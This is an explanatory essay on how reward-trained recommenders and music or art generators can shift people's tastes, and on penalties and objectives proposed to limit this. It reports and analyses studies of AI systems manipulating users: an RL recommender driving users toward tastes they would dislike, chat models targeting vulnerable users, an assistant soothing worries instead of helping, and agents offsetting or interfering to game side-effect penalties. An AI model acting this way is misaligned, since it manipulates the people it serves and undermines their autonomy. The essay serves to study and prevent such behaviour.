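Letting people choose a jury also gives the generator a new way to gain from exposure. Listeners who have grown fond of B will tend to choose a jury that likes B, so if the developer rewards the generator for popularity, it will get more reward by making more listeners fond of B. The developer can prevent this by scoring each work only by the jury it was made for, however many listeners choose that jury, and by recruiting juries without regard to their popularity.

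## Penalizing the estimated change in taste

Panels replace the audience's judgment with someone else's. A developer who wants to keep live reward, which costs little and never goes out of date, can instead subtract an estimate of how much the generator has changed people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Three of them later helped write the 2024 paper on DR-MDPs, models in which tastes can change.

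### Inferring tastes from choices

Nobody can observe a taste directly, so the method starts from an assumption about how tastes produce choices. A person sees a list of items and picks one. The chance of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the list) × e^(β × liking for x)

where β measures how consistently people choose what they like best. With two equally common items and β at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The share corrects for what the recommender decided to display. Listeners who value A at 6 and B at 4 pick A 88% of the time from a list that is half A and half B. If nine songs in ten on the list are B, they pick B 55% of the time, although they still prefer A. A developer who only counted plays would conclude that their taste had changed.

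Next, the developer trains a neural network on the lists and choices that platforms already log. The network takes one person's history and outputs an estimate of that person's tastes at the next step, as a probability distribution. The choice formula turns this estimate into a prediction of what the person will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors. Training doesn't require direct measurements of taste.

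The developer can then test a new recommender on the trained network before releasing it to people. The developer draws a list from the recommender, draws a choice from the network's predictions, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs estimates how people's tastes would change.

Computing the penalty also requires estimating the tastes that the same people would have had under a different system, and many of them have already used an existing one. Carroll and colleagues trained one network to infer initial tastes from later choices, and another to predict how those tastes would have developed under a different recommender. The second network was generally less accurate than the networks for the easier tasks.

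### Safe shifts

The developer still has to decide which changes in taste are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid answering this directly by naming a few "safe shifts" and treating any large departure from them as suspect. This will penalize some harmless systems, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

They use two safe shifts. In the first, which they call a very crude proposal, people keep their initial tastes. The second is natural taste change, ideally that of someone who could see and take in everything available. No such person exists, so they approximate it with a recommender that shows random items.

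The distance between a system's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ average of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Here xₜ is the item the person picks at step t, uₜ is the person's tastes under the system, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the tastes they would have had under the safe shift. Since x · u is the person's liking for the item, D is how much more people enjoy their choices than they would have with the safe tastes. For the songs, taking the tastes listeners would have had without the generator as the natural ones, it comes to this:

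| | A ten times | B ten times | A five times, then C five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live total | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| Distance from initial tastes | 0 | 40 | 35 |
| Distance from natural tastes | 0 | 40 | 0 |

This measure covers only what people pick. Ten rounds of B also halve the listeners' liking for A and remove their taste for C, but neither loss counts, because the generator never plays A or C. D can also be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus, if people enjoy their choices less than they would have with the safe tastes.

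The penalized objective subtracts both distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, from the live total. Each distance contains the live total once, so the live total ends up multiplied by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂. Dividing everything by that factor gives the form that Carroll and colleagues use:

live total + w₁ × (total by initial tastes) + w₂ × (total by natural tastes)

where w₁ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂), and likewise for w₂. Penalties of one third each give weights of 1. So the penalty amounts to blending live reward with initial reward and with a reward based on natural tastes. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, the live total drops out and only the other two rewards remain. If they add up to more than 1, the system gains when people enjoy their choices less.

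### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights decides what the song generator releases:

| Weight on initial tastes | Weight on natural tastes | A ten times | B ten times | A, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 72 | **88** | 86.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 180 | 160 | **190** |
| 2 | 1 | **240** | 200 | 230 |

With both weights at 0.1, the penalty is too weak to stop the generator from shifting the audience's taste toward B. With both at 1, the generator releases A, then switches to C as the audience's taste shifts there. Doubling the weight on initial tastes makes it release A in all ten rounds.

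Judged by initial tastes, a schedule of ten rounds of B and a schedule of A followed by C are both worth 40, so the initial-taste term can't separate the schedule that pushes people's tastes from the one that follows them. The natural-taste term separates them at any weight above one seventh. The initial-taste term only makes the generator less likely to release C. With a natural-taste weight of 1, C wins from round 6 as long as the initial-taste weight is below 1.5.

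The initial-taste term still has one advantage, because a developer can record initial tastes in a survey but has to estimate natural tastes after the release. Carroll and colleagues describe the weighted sum as a way to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value.

### What happened to simulated users

In their simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and liking runs from −1 to 1, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Everyone starts with tastes near 130°. At each step people move their tastes slightly towards whatever they expect their feed to contain, because those tastes are easier to satisfy. This rule adapts an economic model in which people partly choose their preferences.

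The researchers also built in an incentive for the recommender to change users' tastes. Users with tastes near 270° choose very consistently (β = 4), so a recommender can serve them well, while users with tastes near 80° choose much less consistently (β = 1). Under random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction from the one in which a recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed them.

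Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and trained the network on 7,500 of them. They then trained two kinds of recommender, with and without the penalty. A myopic one maximizes the reward from the next choice. The other uses reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize the total over the long run. Both penalty weights were 1. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users:

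| Recommender | Engagement | Total by initial tastes | Total by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL got the most engagement by moving people to tastes they would not otherwise have had. Judged by their natural tastes, they would on balance have disliked what they were choosing. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher sum is weak evidence of benefit, because the penalized recommender was trained on that sum. The drop in engagement is more informative, because it is what a company would lose by using the penalty.

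The last row also contains a sign of staleness, since the penalized recommender's items suited people's initial tastes better than their current ones. Enjoyment of these items was 5.28 by people's current tastes, but would have been 6.21 by their initial tastes.

A real developer has no access to people's true tastes and can't safely train a new system on live users. So Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with the network in place of the users. They scored the resulting recommenders twice, once with the true simulated tastes and once with the network's estimates:

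| RL recommender trained on the network | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked, and the estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly. But the network gave the unpenalized recommender, which changed people's tastes, more than twice its true score. Most of the error came from natural tastes, where the network estimated 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. For the penalized recommender, which left people's tastes alone, the network's estimate on natural tastes was 4.41 and the true value was 4.43.

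The network also depends on the assumed choice formula. When the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong β, it still predicted tastes about as well as a method that knew exactly how tastes change, but larger errors made the results worse. The developer can detect such errors by comparing the choices the formula predicts with the ones people make. The simulated users always had to pick something from the list, but real listeners can turn the music off, so the formula would have to include that as another option.

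### Compared with what

The penalty treats natural tastes as the standard, but researchers have long argued over what a system's effects should be compared with. The question comes up whenever someone tries to keep an AI agent from causing needless damage, or side effects, while it does its job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

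task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. A large enough gain can still justify some damage. An agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, but one that has to cross a room walks around a vase instead of knocking it over. A penalty on taste change likewise discourages influence without forbidding it.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in tiny simulated worlds. The simplest is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but a penalty based on the starting state counts the eaten sushi as damage. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it, which they call interference. A penalty on any departure from initial tastes could similarly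 reward a music generator for keeping listeners from discovering C. The distance formula for recommenders is milder, because it penalizes the generator for a new love of C only if the generator plays C.

The second baseline is inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another test the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent is then penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. With several of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. For a generator, the equivalent would be teaching listeners to enjoy a difficult style, collecting the reward, and then putting them off the style again to stop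 the penalty.

Stepwise inaction compares the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change is counted once, when it happens, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by undoing the change later. In the tests this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both cases forward with the agent inactive and compare the results.

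The song example shows how much the correction matters. The second consecutive B song raises the value of B from 4 to 9. Subtracting those 5 points once lowers the total for ten rounds of B from 80 to 75, the same as for A followed by C. Subtracting them for each of the eight remaining rounds in which the change lasts lowers the total to 40.

Even the corrected version doesn't penalize an effect that would also have followed from doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee over the seats gets no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, if a rival's generator is about to shift the audience's taste toward B, this generator can do it first without penalty.

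Taste may also change in more than one way without the generator. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments in which small differences can grow, compares the whole range of outcomes with and without the agent. Music probably needs the same comparison, since the same songs became hits in some of the Music Lab's worlds and flops in others. Suppose C would catch on in only half of the possible worlds without the generator. On average, listeners from round 6 would value it at 5.5, less than A. If the penalty uses that average and both weights are 1, the generator keeps releasing A even in a world where C has caught on, because A scores 18 points a round and C scores 16.5.

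### Making influence worthless

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can change the reward so that shifting people's tastes earns nothing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes counting only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through what it calls delicate parts of the world, such as political beliefs and tastes. It is hard to say what state these parts should be in, and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them.

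In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. Path-specific training scores the short way as if the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. A song generator trained like this would not teach people to like B, but if they came to like C for some other reason, it could still adapt to that.

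To score an action this way, the developer has to estimate how the delicate part would have developed undisturbed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how tastes usually change, or holding tastes fixed. A frozen reward model does the last of these. Decoupled approval is a special case of simulating a policy.

They tested all three estimates in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They scored the learners in its outer loop by users' estimated undisturbed interests instead of their current ones. With all three estimates, interests drifted more slowly, recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training time rose by less than 15%. A company that picks among versions of a generator by how long each holds its audience could score them the same way, if it had a good enough estimate.

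The drift slowed but didn't stop. Users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a random recommender changed their interests, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only when the delicate part is stable, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are already influenced from many directions. Taste in music would be less stable if repetition alone makes people fond of things.

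They also acknowledge that, except for effects over a single step, experiments can't identify these quantities without further assumptions, so a developer needs a simulator or some approximation. Someone also has to make the ethical choice of what counts as delicate.

### Natural shifts as a reward and as a limit

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give two objectives that build on natural taste change more directly than the penalty does. Under the natural-shift objective, each step is scored by the tastes people would have had at that time without the system:

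Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no system) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The inner sum averages over the tastes people might have had, weighted by their probability. The constrained objective keeps live reward, but allows only policies under which each path that tastes could take is as likely as it would be without the system.

The natural-shift and constrained objectives both select A followed by C in the song example, for 75 points. The natural-shift objective values B at 4 throughout. The constrained objective rules out two consecutive rounds of B, and A followed by C earns the most live reward among the remaining schedules.

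The example makes this easier than it would be in practice, because A and C songs don't change anyone's taste. If every song a person hears has some small effect, the constraint rules out all of them. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constrained objective allows only doing nothing. The natural-shift objective avoids this problem, but it can still lead to bad influence. Derek, who longs to be a poet, would keep that longing if nobody interfered, so an assistant that follows his natural tastes pushes him into a life he will hate.

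Both objectives also give up the benefits of good influence. A generator that introduced people to demanding music they came to love would get no reward for it under the natural-shift objective, and would violate the constraint under the constrained one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should try to govern it responsibly instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. That view fits a penalty better than a ban, because a penalty still allows influence whose benefits outweigh it.

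### From recommenders to generators

All of this work concerns agents in toy worlds or systems that choose from existing items. Changes in taste are harder to estimate for a generator, and the estimates are easier to exploit.

A recommender's items have known features and a record of who chose them. The simulated circle contained every possible item, and the training data covered lists centred on every part of it. Data like these would not cover a new kind of song, just as a baseline survey would not. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a system can recover a person's initial tastes only if the items it has shown them vary in every direction in which tastes can vary.

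A generator also has no obvious counterpart to the random recommender. The developer could use a service that plays human-made songs at random, the generator before reward training, or no generator at all. Randomness doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, random recommendations polarize people unless the designer fits the randomization to each person's initial tastes, which keeps those tastes where they were. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) reports that, for action titles, uniformly random recommendations had a 16% chance of causing harm, against 5.5% for the best policy.

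In the song example, a careless choice of baseline changes which schedule scores higher. Suppose the developer defines natural tastes as those listeners would have after hearing a random song of kind A, B or C each round. The chance of two consecutive B songs within ten rounds is 58%, so more often than not the random generator itself teaches the audience to like B. With both weights at 1, ten rounds of B score 173.7 points under this baseline, A followed by C scores 173.1 and ten rounds of A score 171.8. When the baseline was the generator's absence, A followed by C scored 190 and ten rounds of B scored 160. The best schedule under the random baseline is three rounds of A followed by seven of B, at about 176.

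Errors in the estimate can have the same effect. With both weights at 0.2, A followed by C beats ten rounds of B by 98 to 96, and overestimating the listeners' natural liking for B by one point per round eliminates the lead. With both weights at 1, it takes an error of three points. Larger weights therefore protect better against a poor estimate, but they also make the generator less responsive to what people currently enjoy.

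The penalty comes from a learned model, so a generator can overoptimize against it just as it can against a frozen reward model. If the network wrongly predicts that people would have come to like some kind of B song anyway, songs of that kind will escape the penalty, and the generator will make more of them. The simulated recommender had little room to exploit such errors because it chose among only six kinds of list, whereas a music generator can produce almost any sound. The network's errors were also largest for the unpenalized recommender, which is concerning because a generator that has escaped the penalty behaves much like one without it.

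A limited search found no test of the penalty on real people or on a generator since 2024. Researchers do study how real recommenders affect people, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points to work on how music recommendations change listening over time. The *Harm Mitigation* experiment reports results for 100 users and weighs clicks against harm, but doesn't penalize a shift in taste. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper still lists realistic settings with real human data as future work.

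A music service could run part of such a test without training anything against the penalty. It would fit the network to its logs, use it to predict how listeners' tastes will develop without the generator, and compare the predictions with the later choices of held-out users. If the predictions fail for these users, the developer has no reason to trust them for people who have already heard the generator.

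## Telling legitimate cultural change from change the generator causes

Even a perfect prediction of how tastes would develop without the generator would show only which changes the generator caused, and a developer would still have to decide which of those are bad. Artists have often had to change people's taste before anyone liked their work. The broadest objection to anchors is that any reward based on existing judgments will score new movements poorly, because existing judges usually reject them at first.

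### The Salon Effect

Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, makes this objection to the way developers train image generators. The Salon was France's official art exhibition, and in the nineteenth century painters had few other ways to make a name. Li's argument, from a workshop on human-AI creativity, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers fit image generators to the present preferences of the people who rate pictures.
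2. The art establishment first refused every movement that overturned an entrenched style, including Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus.
3. Rejection by current taste has therefore been a necessary condition for such movements, and training on present preferences removes whatever current taste rejects.
4. So this training can't produce a new movement by itself.

Li calls this suppression the Salon Effect. The main example is *Olympia*, Édouard Manet's painting of a prostitute who looks straight at the viewer. A reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored it below the average academic painting. Li describes that score as correct for its time but wrong about history.

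Developers fit generators to present preferences, but reward models also misjudge art that people accepted long ago. Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3 gives a flower study by the Impressionist Pierre-Auguste Renoir 8.44, while ordinary pictures from Google's generator Nano Banana average 12.1. Scores for different subjects aren't strictly comparable, and HPSv3 learned mostly from photographs and AI pictures. Still, Renoir's style is no longer new, so the Salon Effect can't explain its low score. A developer could correct this kind of error by asking people who admire painting today.

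### What happened in Paris

The 1863 Salon supports Li's history up to a point. Artists submitted over 5,000 works, and according to Rehs Galleries the jury accepted 2,217. EBSCO's *Paris's Salon des Refusés Opens* describes a jury that wanted high moral themes and a polished finish, and disliked contemporary subjects and sketchy brushwork. After an outcry, Napoleon III let the public judge the refused works at an exhibition next door, the Salon des Refusés. Many visitors ridiculed them, including Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, in which a naked woman picnics with two clothed men. Apollo's *Were the Impressionists really so shocking?* recounts that critics called the 31 exhibitors at the first Impressionist exhibition, in 1874, rebels and lunatics.

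*Olympia* is a poor example of refusal, though, because the Salon jury accepted it in 1865 despite disapproving of its subject (Harris and Zucker). The hostility came after the opening. *Édouard Manet's Olympia Makes US Debut This Fall* (Schiffman, 2023) quotes Manet's complaint to the poet Charles Baudelaire that "They are raining insults on me". A reward model trained on the public's reactions might have scored the painting low, as Li supposes, but one trained on the jury's decisions would have scored it as a success.

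Critics praised some of the works that the Salon jury refused in 1863. Most reviewers thought James McNeill Whistler's *The White Girl* was the best thing in the exhibition of refused works, and EBSCO cites a 1983 article by Alan Krell which found that many critics responded favourably to Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*. A generator trained on those reviewers' judgments instead of the jury's would have received some reward for painting like Whistler.

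### Rejection as a sign of merit

Even if important new work usually meets rejection, rejection is weak evidence that a work is important, because people remember the rejected artists who later succeeded and forget the rest. Thomson's *The Paris Salon of Fifty Years Ago* names eight painters refused in 1863 whom he ranked among the most gifted of the period. According to VMFA, a museum in Virginia, the jury accepted 988 of 3,000 artists, so it turned away about 2,000. The exhibition of refused works included mediocre ones, and over 600 artists withdrew, some because they feared their work would hang beside much worse paintings.

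Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 works submitted in 1863 were landmarks, and that the jury refused 15 of them and accepted five. These two figures are invented, and they assume a very bad jury. The chances are then:

- A refused work is a landmark: 15 out of about 2,783, or 0.5%.
- An accepted work is a landmark: 5 out of 2,217, or 0.2%.

Refusal more than doubles the chance that a work is a landmark, but there are still about 185 other refused works for every refused landmark. A generator rewarded for being disliked would mostly make bad pictures. Li doesn't propose such a reward and says only that rejection is necessary, which gives no way to identify the few refused works that matter.

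Li also concedes that rejection isn't always necessary, since patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance. The claim therefore covers only movements that overturned an entrenched regime. That makes it almost true by definition, because a regime that welcomes a new style doesn't need overturning. The Renaissance shows that judges applying current taste can reward a great change in art if they are open to it. The remaining objection is that a developer can't count on having such judges.

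Economic evidence from Paris suggests relying on more than one judge. In *Liberalizing art*, Etro, Marchesi and Stepanova (2020) compared how prices for Impressionist and academic painters changed from before to after 1880, when the French government gave up control of the Salon. They found that the end of the old system helped start the Impressionists' relative rise. Higher prices show more demand, which isn't the same as merit, but they do suggest that a single official jury had been holding the Impressionists back. That is a reason to train generators on several separate juries and to avoid averaging them into one.

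### Constraints supplied by people

Li's own remedy does not change the reward. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that artistic styles are coherent responses to particular materials, technologies and ideas, and that a model that learns from pictures without those conditions picks up the look of a style without the rules that produced it. A human collaborator should therefore supply a constraint for the model to respond to. A photographer might ask for portraits that would still be readable on a cheap black-and-white printer, and a style might grow out of solving that problem. Li offers this as a hypothesis, and it would be hard to test, because we can't observe which styles would have emerged in the 1860s without portable paints and railways.

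This remedy needs a suitable reward, because training with a reward model that prefers polished pictures whatever the request will teach the generator to ignore the constraint. Guo and colleagues' paired requests, one plain and one for qualities people normally dislike, can also test whether a generator ignores such constraints. When a reward model judges both pictures against the plain description, a generator that follows both requests should score much lower on the second. Nano Banana's average HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points. The score for DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev that developers had trained partly on a popular aesthetic reward, fell by only 1.1. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's second picture fitted the unusual request no better than its first.

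Nano Banana follows unpopular requests and also makes highly rated conventional pictures, so a generator can do the first without losing the popular style. Guo and colleagues recommend letting users turn aesthetic tuning down or off. That protects an artist who already knows what to ask for, but it doesn't settle what the generator should show everyone else, whose taste it may change.

### A listener who learns to love a style

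Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, calls this wider difficulty the value change problem. People's values can change, sometimes legitimately and sometimes not, and AI systems increasingly take part in those changes. She warns that AI systems could cause illegitimate change or prevent legitimate change. Anchors mainly address the first risk and can make the second worse.

Suppose a listener, Nadia, leaves a generator's songs playing while she works. Some are kind B, a style that hardly any human musicians play. She values it at 4 in the first week and 9 two months later, and she now looks for it on her own. Four tests might show whether this change was legitimate.

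#### Would it have happened anyway?

The generator influenced Nadia in the sense that Carroll and colleagues use, because she would probably never have heard B without it.

A friend who lent her the same songs would have influenced her just as much, and nobody would call that illegitimate. Their definition identifies what caused a change, not whether the change is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, such as teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, may be built mainly to influence people. Natural taste change isn't necessarily good either, since it includes the effects of advertising and of radio stations being paid to play certain songs.

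#### Did it bypass her judgment?

Another test is how the change happened. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objected to this when it happens without the person noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately shaping one's own character and from learning through experience.

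Guo and colleagues worry that users will learn to want glossy pictures because generators keep making them, which is close to Elster's fable. Nadia's case is different because her options grew, but she may not have exercised much judgment either. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that merely seeing unfamiliar words and symbols more often makes people rate them more favourably. Nadia may have come to like B in the same way, since she heard it while thinking about her work.

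Much ordinary taste would fail a strict version of this test, because people often grow fond of songs that play in shops or that their parents liked. A more usable version would be based on things a developer controls, such as whether Nadia could easily skip the songs, whether she knew why the service was playing them, and whether it kept offering her other music. If the generator had learned to play B only when she was tired or lonely, it would clearly fail, as Williams and Carroll's chat models did when they singled out vulnerable users.

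Elster also suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the old options return, while preferences learned from experience persist. A developer could pause the generator for a few months, offer Nadia a wide choice of other music and see whether she still likes B. If she loses interest, the taste depended on repetition. If the taste lasts, that is some evidence that she learned it from experience, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the conspiracy theories Bob came to believe would probably survive a pause too.

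Music may call for a looser standard than other subjects. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes in people's moral preferences that come from exposure and reflection, and to ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. They contrast kidney allocation with entertainment, where following the wrong preference only leaves some demand unmet. But their rule is hard to apply to a generator, because exposure to the generator's works is the influence in dispute.

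#### Is she glad afterwards?

Most people would settle the matter by asking Nadia. She says that she loves B and is glad to have found it. Carroll and colleagues turn this idea into the final-reward objective, which scores every round by the tastes people have at the end:

Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θ_H is the audience's tastes after the last round, H. People often judge better in hindsight, but the objective ignores how the final tastes came about. A generator can therefore score well by making people satisfied with whatever it gave them. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence.

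In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction learns to calm her worries about her health, because that works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of the assistant, which would have horrified her when she made the original request.

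In the song example, final reward favours changing people's taste even more than live reward does. With live reward, pushing B scores higher than A only if there are at least four rounds. With final reward, listeners who now value B at 9 also score the early rounds at 9, so B beats A by 18 to 12 after only two rounds. Ten rounds of B total 90, and so do ten rounds of C, because by then listeners have come to like C on their own. Final reward therefore doesn't distinguish a taste the generator created from one people developed without it.

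Carroll and colleagues note that the usual training of chat assistants resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it. People can therefore approve of a reply because it flatters them or hides information.

A stricter version of this test would first tell Nadia how the change came about. Some people do reconsider once told, and the trained writers who learned that they had preferred AI passages began to doubt their own judgment. The stricter test would rule out approval that depends on not knowing the cause, but someone like Bob might still be grateful to a system after learning how it changed his taste.

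#### Did she ask for it?

The last test is whether Nadia wanted the change beforehand. If she had told the service that she wanted to learn to enjoy unfamiliar music, the generator would have been helping her carry out her own plan. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes this kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018), arguing that people can rationally work towards values they don't yet hold, though they don't become different by a single decision. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class and promises herself chocolate if she stays awake. The student doesn't love the music yet, but already has some idea that it is worth loving.

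A developer could build on this by offering a course in which listeners choose a style, agree to hear it for a set period, such as six weeks, and can stop at any time. The generator's reward would come from raters who learned the style from human musicians, so making the course's listeners easier to please would not increase it. Like any panel of such raters, this works only for styles that human musicians already make.

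Asking in advance doesn't guarantee a good result. Derek wanted to be a poet and would hate it once he became one. The test is also too strict, because people can't request an experience they don't know exists, though they can ask in general terms to be surprised. Nadia never asked for B, and few visitors in 1863 wanted someone to teach them to like loose brushwork.

Nadia's case clearly passes one of the tests, fails two, and is uncertain on process. A developer who needs a yes or no must decide which test matters most.

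### Choosing one standard

One way to decide is to pick a set of tastes, θ*, and score everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged-reward objective. One example they give is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In art, the tastes of Hume's ideal critics could serve as θ*.

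The table scores each plan by each of the three sets of tastes in the song example, holding those tastes fixed for all ten rounds. It also assumes that having no generator is worth 5 a round under every set, because listeners still have other music.

| Plan | Initial tastes | Tastes after two rounds of B | Tastes people reach on their own by round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 50 | 50 | 50 |
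| A ten times | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| B ten times | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| C ten times | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| A five times, then C five times | 40 | 25 | 75 |
| A five times, B five times | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| A six times, B four times | 52 | 54 | 52 |

A generator releases A if it follows the first column, B if it follows the second, and C if it follows the third. Choosing a column requires a value judgment, for example that a taste people form by hearing many musicians deserves more weight than one they form by hearing the same generator repeatedly. Neither the numbers in the columns nor better data about listeners can replace that judgment. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective if the developer picks a θ* that leads to good behaviour, but they think this is difficult in complicated settings.

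### Plans that are better by every taste

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing. A plan is unambiguously desirable if every set of tastes that people could reach rates it at least as highly as having no system at all. Formally, for every θ,

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(no system)

where EU_θ is the expected total when the tastes θ score every step. The rule doesn't forbid influence. It allows the system to change people's tastes as long as the resulting plan is no worse than nothing by the old tastes, the new ones and any others within reach.

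In the table, a plan passes only if it scores at least 50 in all three columns. Every plan that passes has five or six rounds of A and the rest B, for the following reason:

- By the tastes that B creates, ten rounds of A are worth only 30. Replacing an A with a B adds 6 points, so reaching 50 takes at least four rounds of B.
- By the initial tastes, ten rounds of A are worth 60, which leaves 10 points to spare. Each B in place of an A uses up 2 of them, so four rounds of B use up 8.
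- Replacing another A with a C would cost 4 points by the initial tastes, and only 2 are left.

So the rule excludes C entirely, although everyone would enjoy it most from round 6. A followed by C scores 40 points by the initial tastes and 25 by the tastes that B creates, so it fails. It would pass only if having no generator were worth 2.5 points a round or less.

Both reasons for excluding C look odd. The initial tastes count for all ten rounds, even though listeners would no longer have them after round 5. The taste for B counts too, even though nobody would have it unless the generator caused it. That taste is the only reason ten rounds of A don't pass. If the developer removed it from the list, ten rounds of A would pass, and so would plans that replace one or two rounds of A with C, though not five. But the rule was supposed to make decisions like removing a taste because the generator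 caused it unnecessary.

When several plans pass, Carroll and colleagues choose among those that no other passing plan beats. One plan beats another if it scores at least as well by every set of tastes and better by at least one. Neither of the two passing combinations here beats the other, because five rounds of B score better by the taste for B and four rounds score better by the other two tastes. In Bob's case, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers who find no other acceptable plan should reconsider whether to build the system.

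That advice makes sense for a system that might turn people into conspiracy theorists. It is very cautious for music, because a song that some listeners would dislike under some possible taste does little harm. In Paris in 1863, the same rule would have allowed an exhibition of Manet only if visitors at the time preferred it to no exhibition, however much their grandchildren enjoyed it. A developer could relax the rule by accepting a small loss under each set of tastes, but would then have to choose how large a loss to accept.

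### Learning from past changes

Another approach is to study how values have changed in the past and train AI systems to follow similar changes. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for morality in *ProgressGym*. They worry that language models help entrench the moral beliefs of their time by repeating them to millions of people. They collected nine centuries of historical text and trained 18 language models on text from different periods.

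The models stand in for people of each period, and other researchers can use them to test methods for keeping up with values as they change, predicting the next change from earlier ones, and managing the feedback between an AI system and the people whose values it affects. The last of these comes closest to the problem of a popular generator that changes its audience's taste.

For art, a developer could do something similar with reviews, exhibition catalogues and sales charts from before the generator existed. They could train a model on how taste changed in those records and use it to estimate how current taste would develop without the generator.

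Extending a trend can predict ratings only when there is a trend. If listeners rate a style 2, 4 and 6 in three successive years, a rating of about 8 is a reasonable prediction for the fourth. In the song example, listeners value C at 2 for five rounds and then at 9, so a method that extends past ratings would still predict 2 for round 6. Li's movements also broke with what came before, and the reviews of 1863 would have been little help in predicting them. A model might do better with earlier signs, such as what young musicians are playing, but nobody appears to have tested this for art.

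A generator that acts on such a prediction can also make it come true. If it releases many C songs in round 3 because a model expects C to catch on, listeners may come to like C because they heard so many of them. To avoid this, the developer would have to use the prediction only to score works, and only after the change has appeared in people who haven't heard the generator's songs.

Many cultural changes in the past came from censorship, propaganda or one class's control of schools, and a model trained to imitate past change will learn from those too. It is easier to call the abolition of slavery progress than the move from Impressionism to Cubism, and it isn't clear that art has an overall direction.

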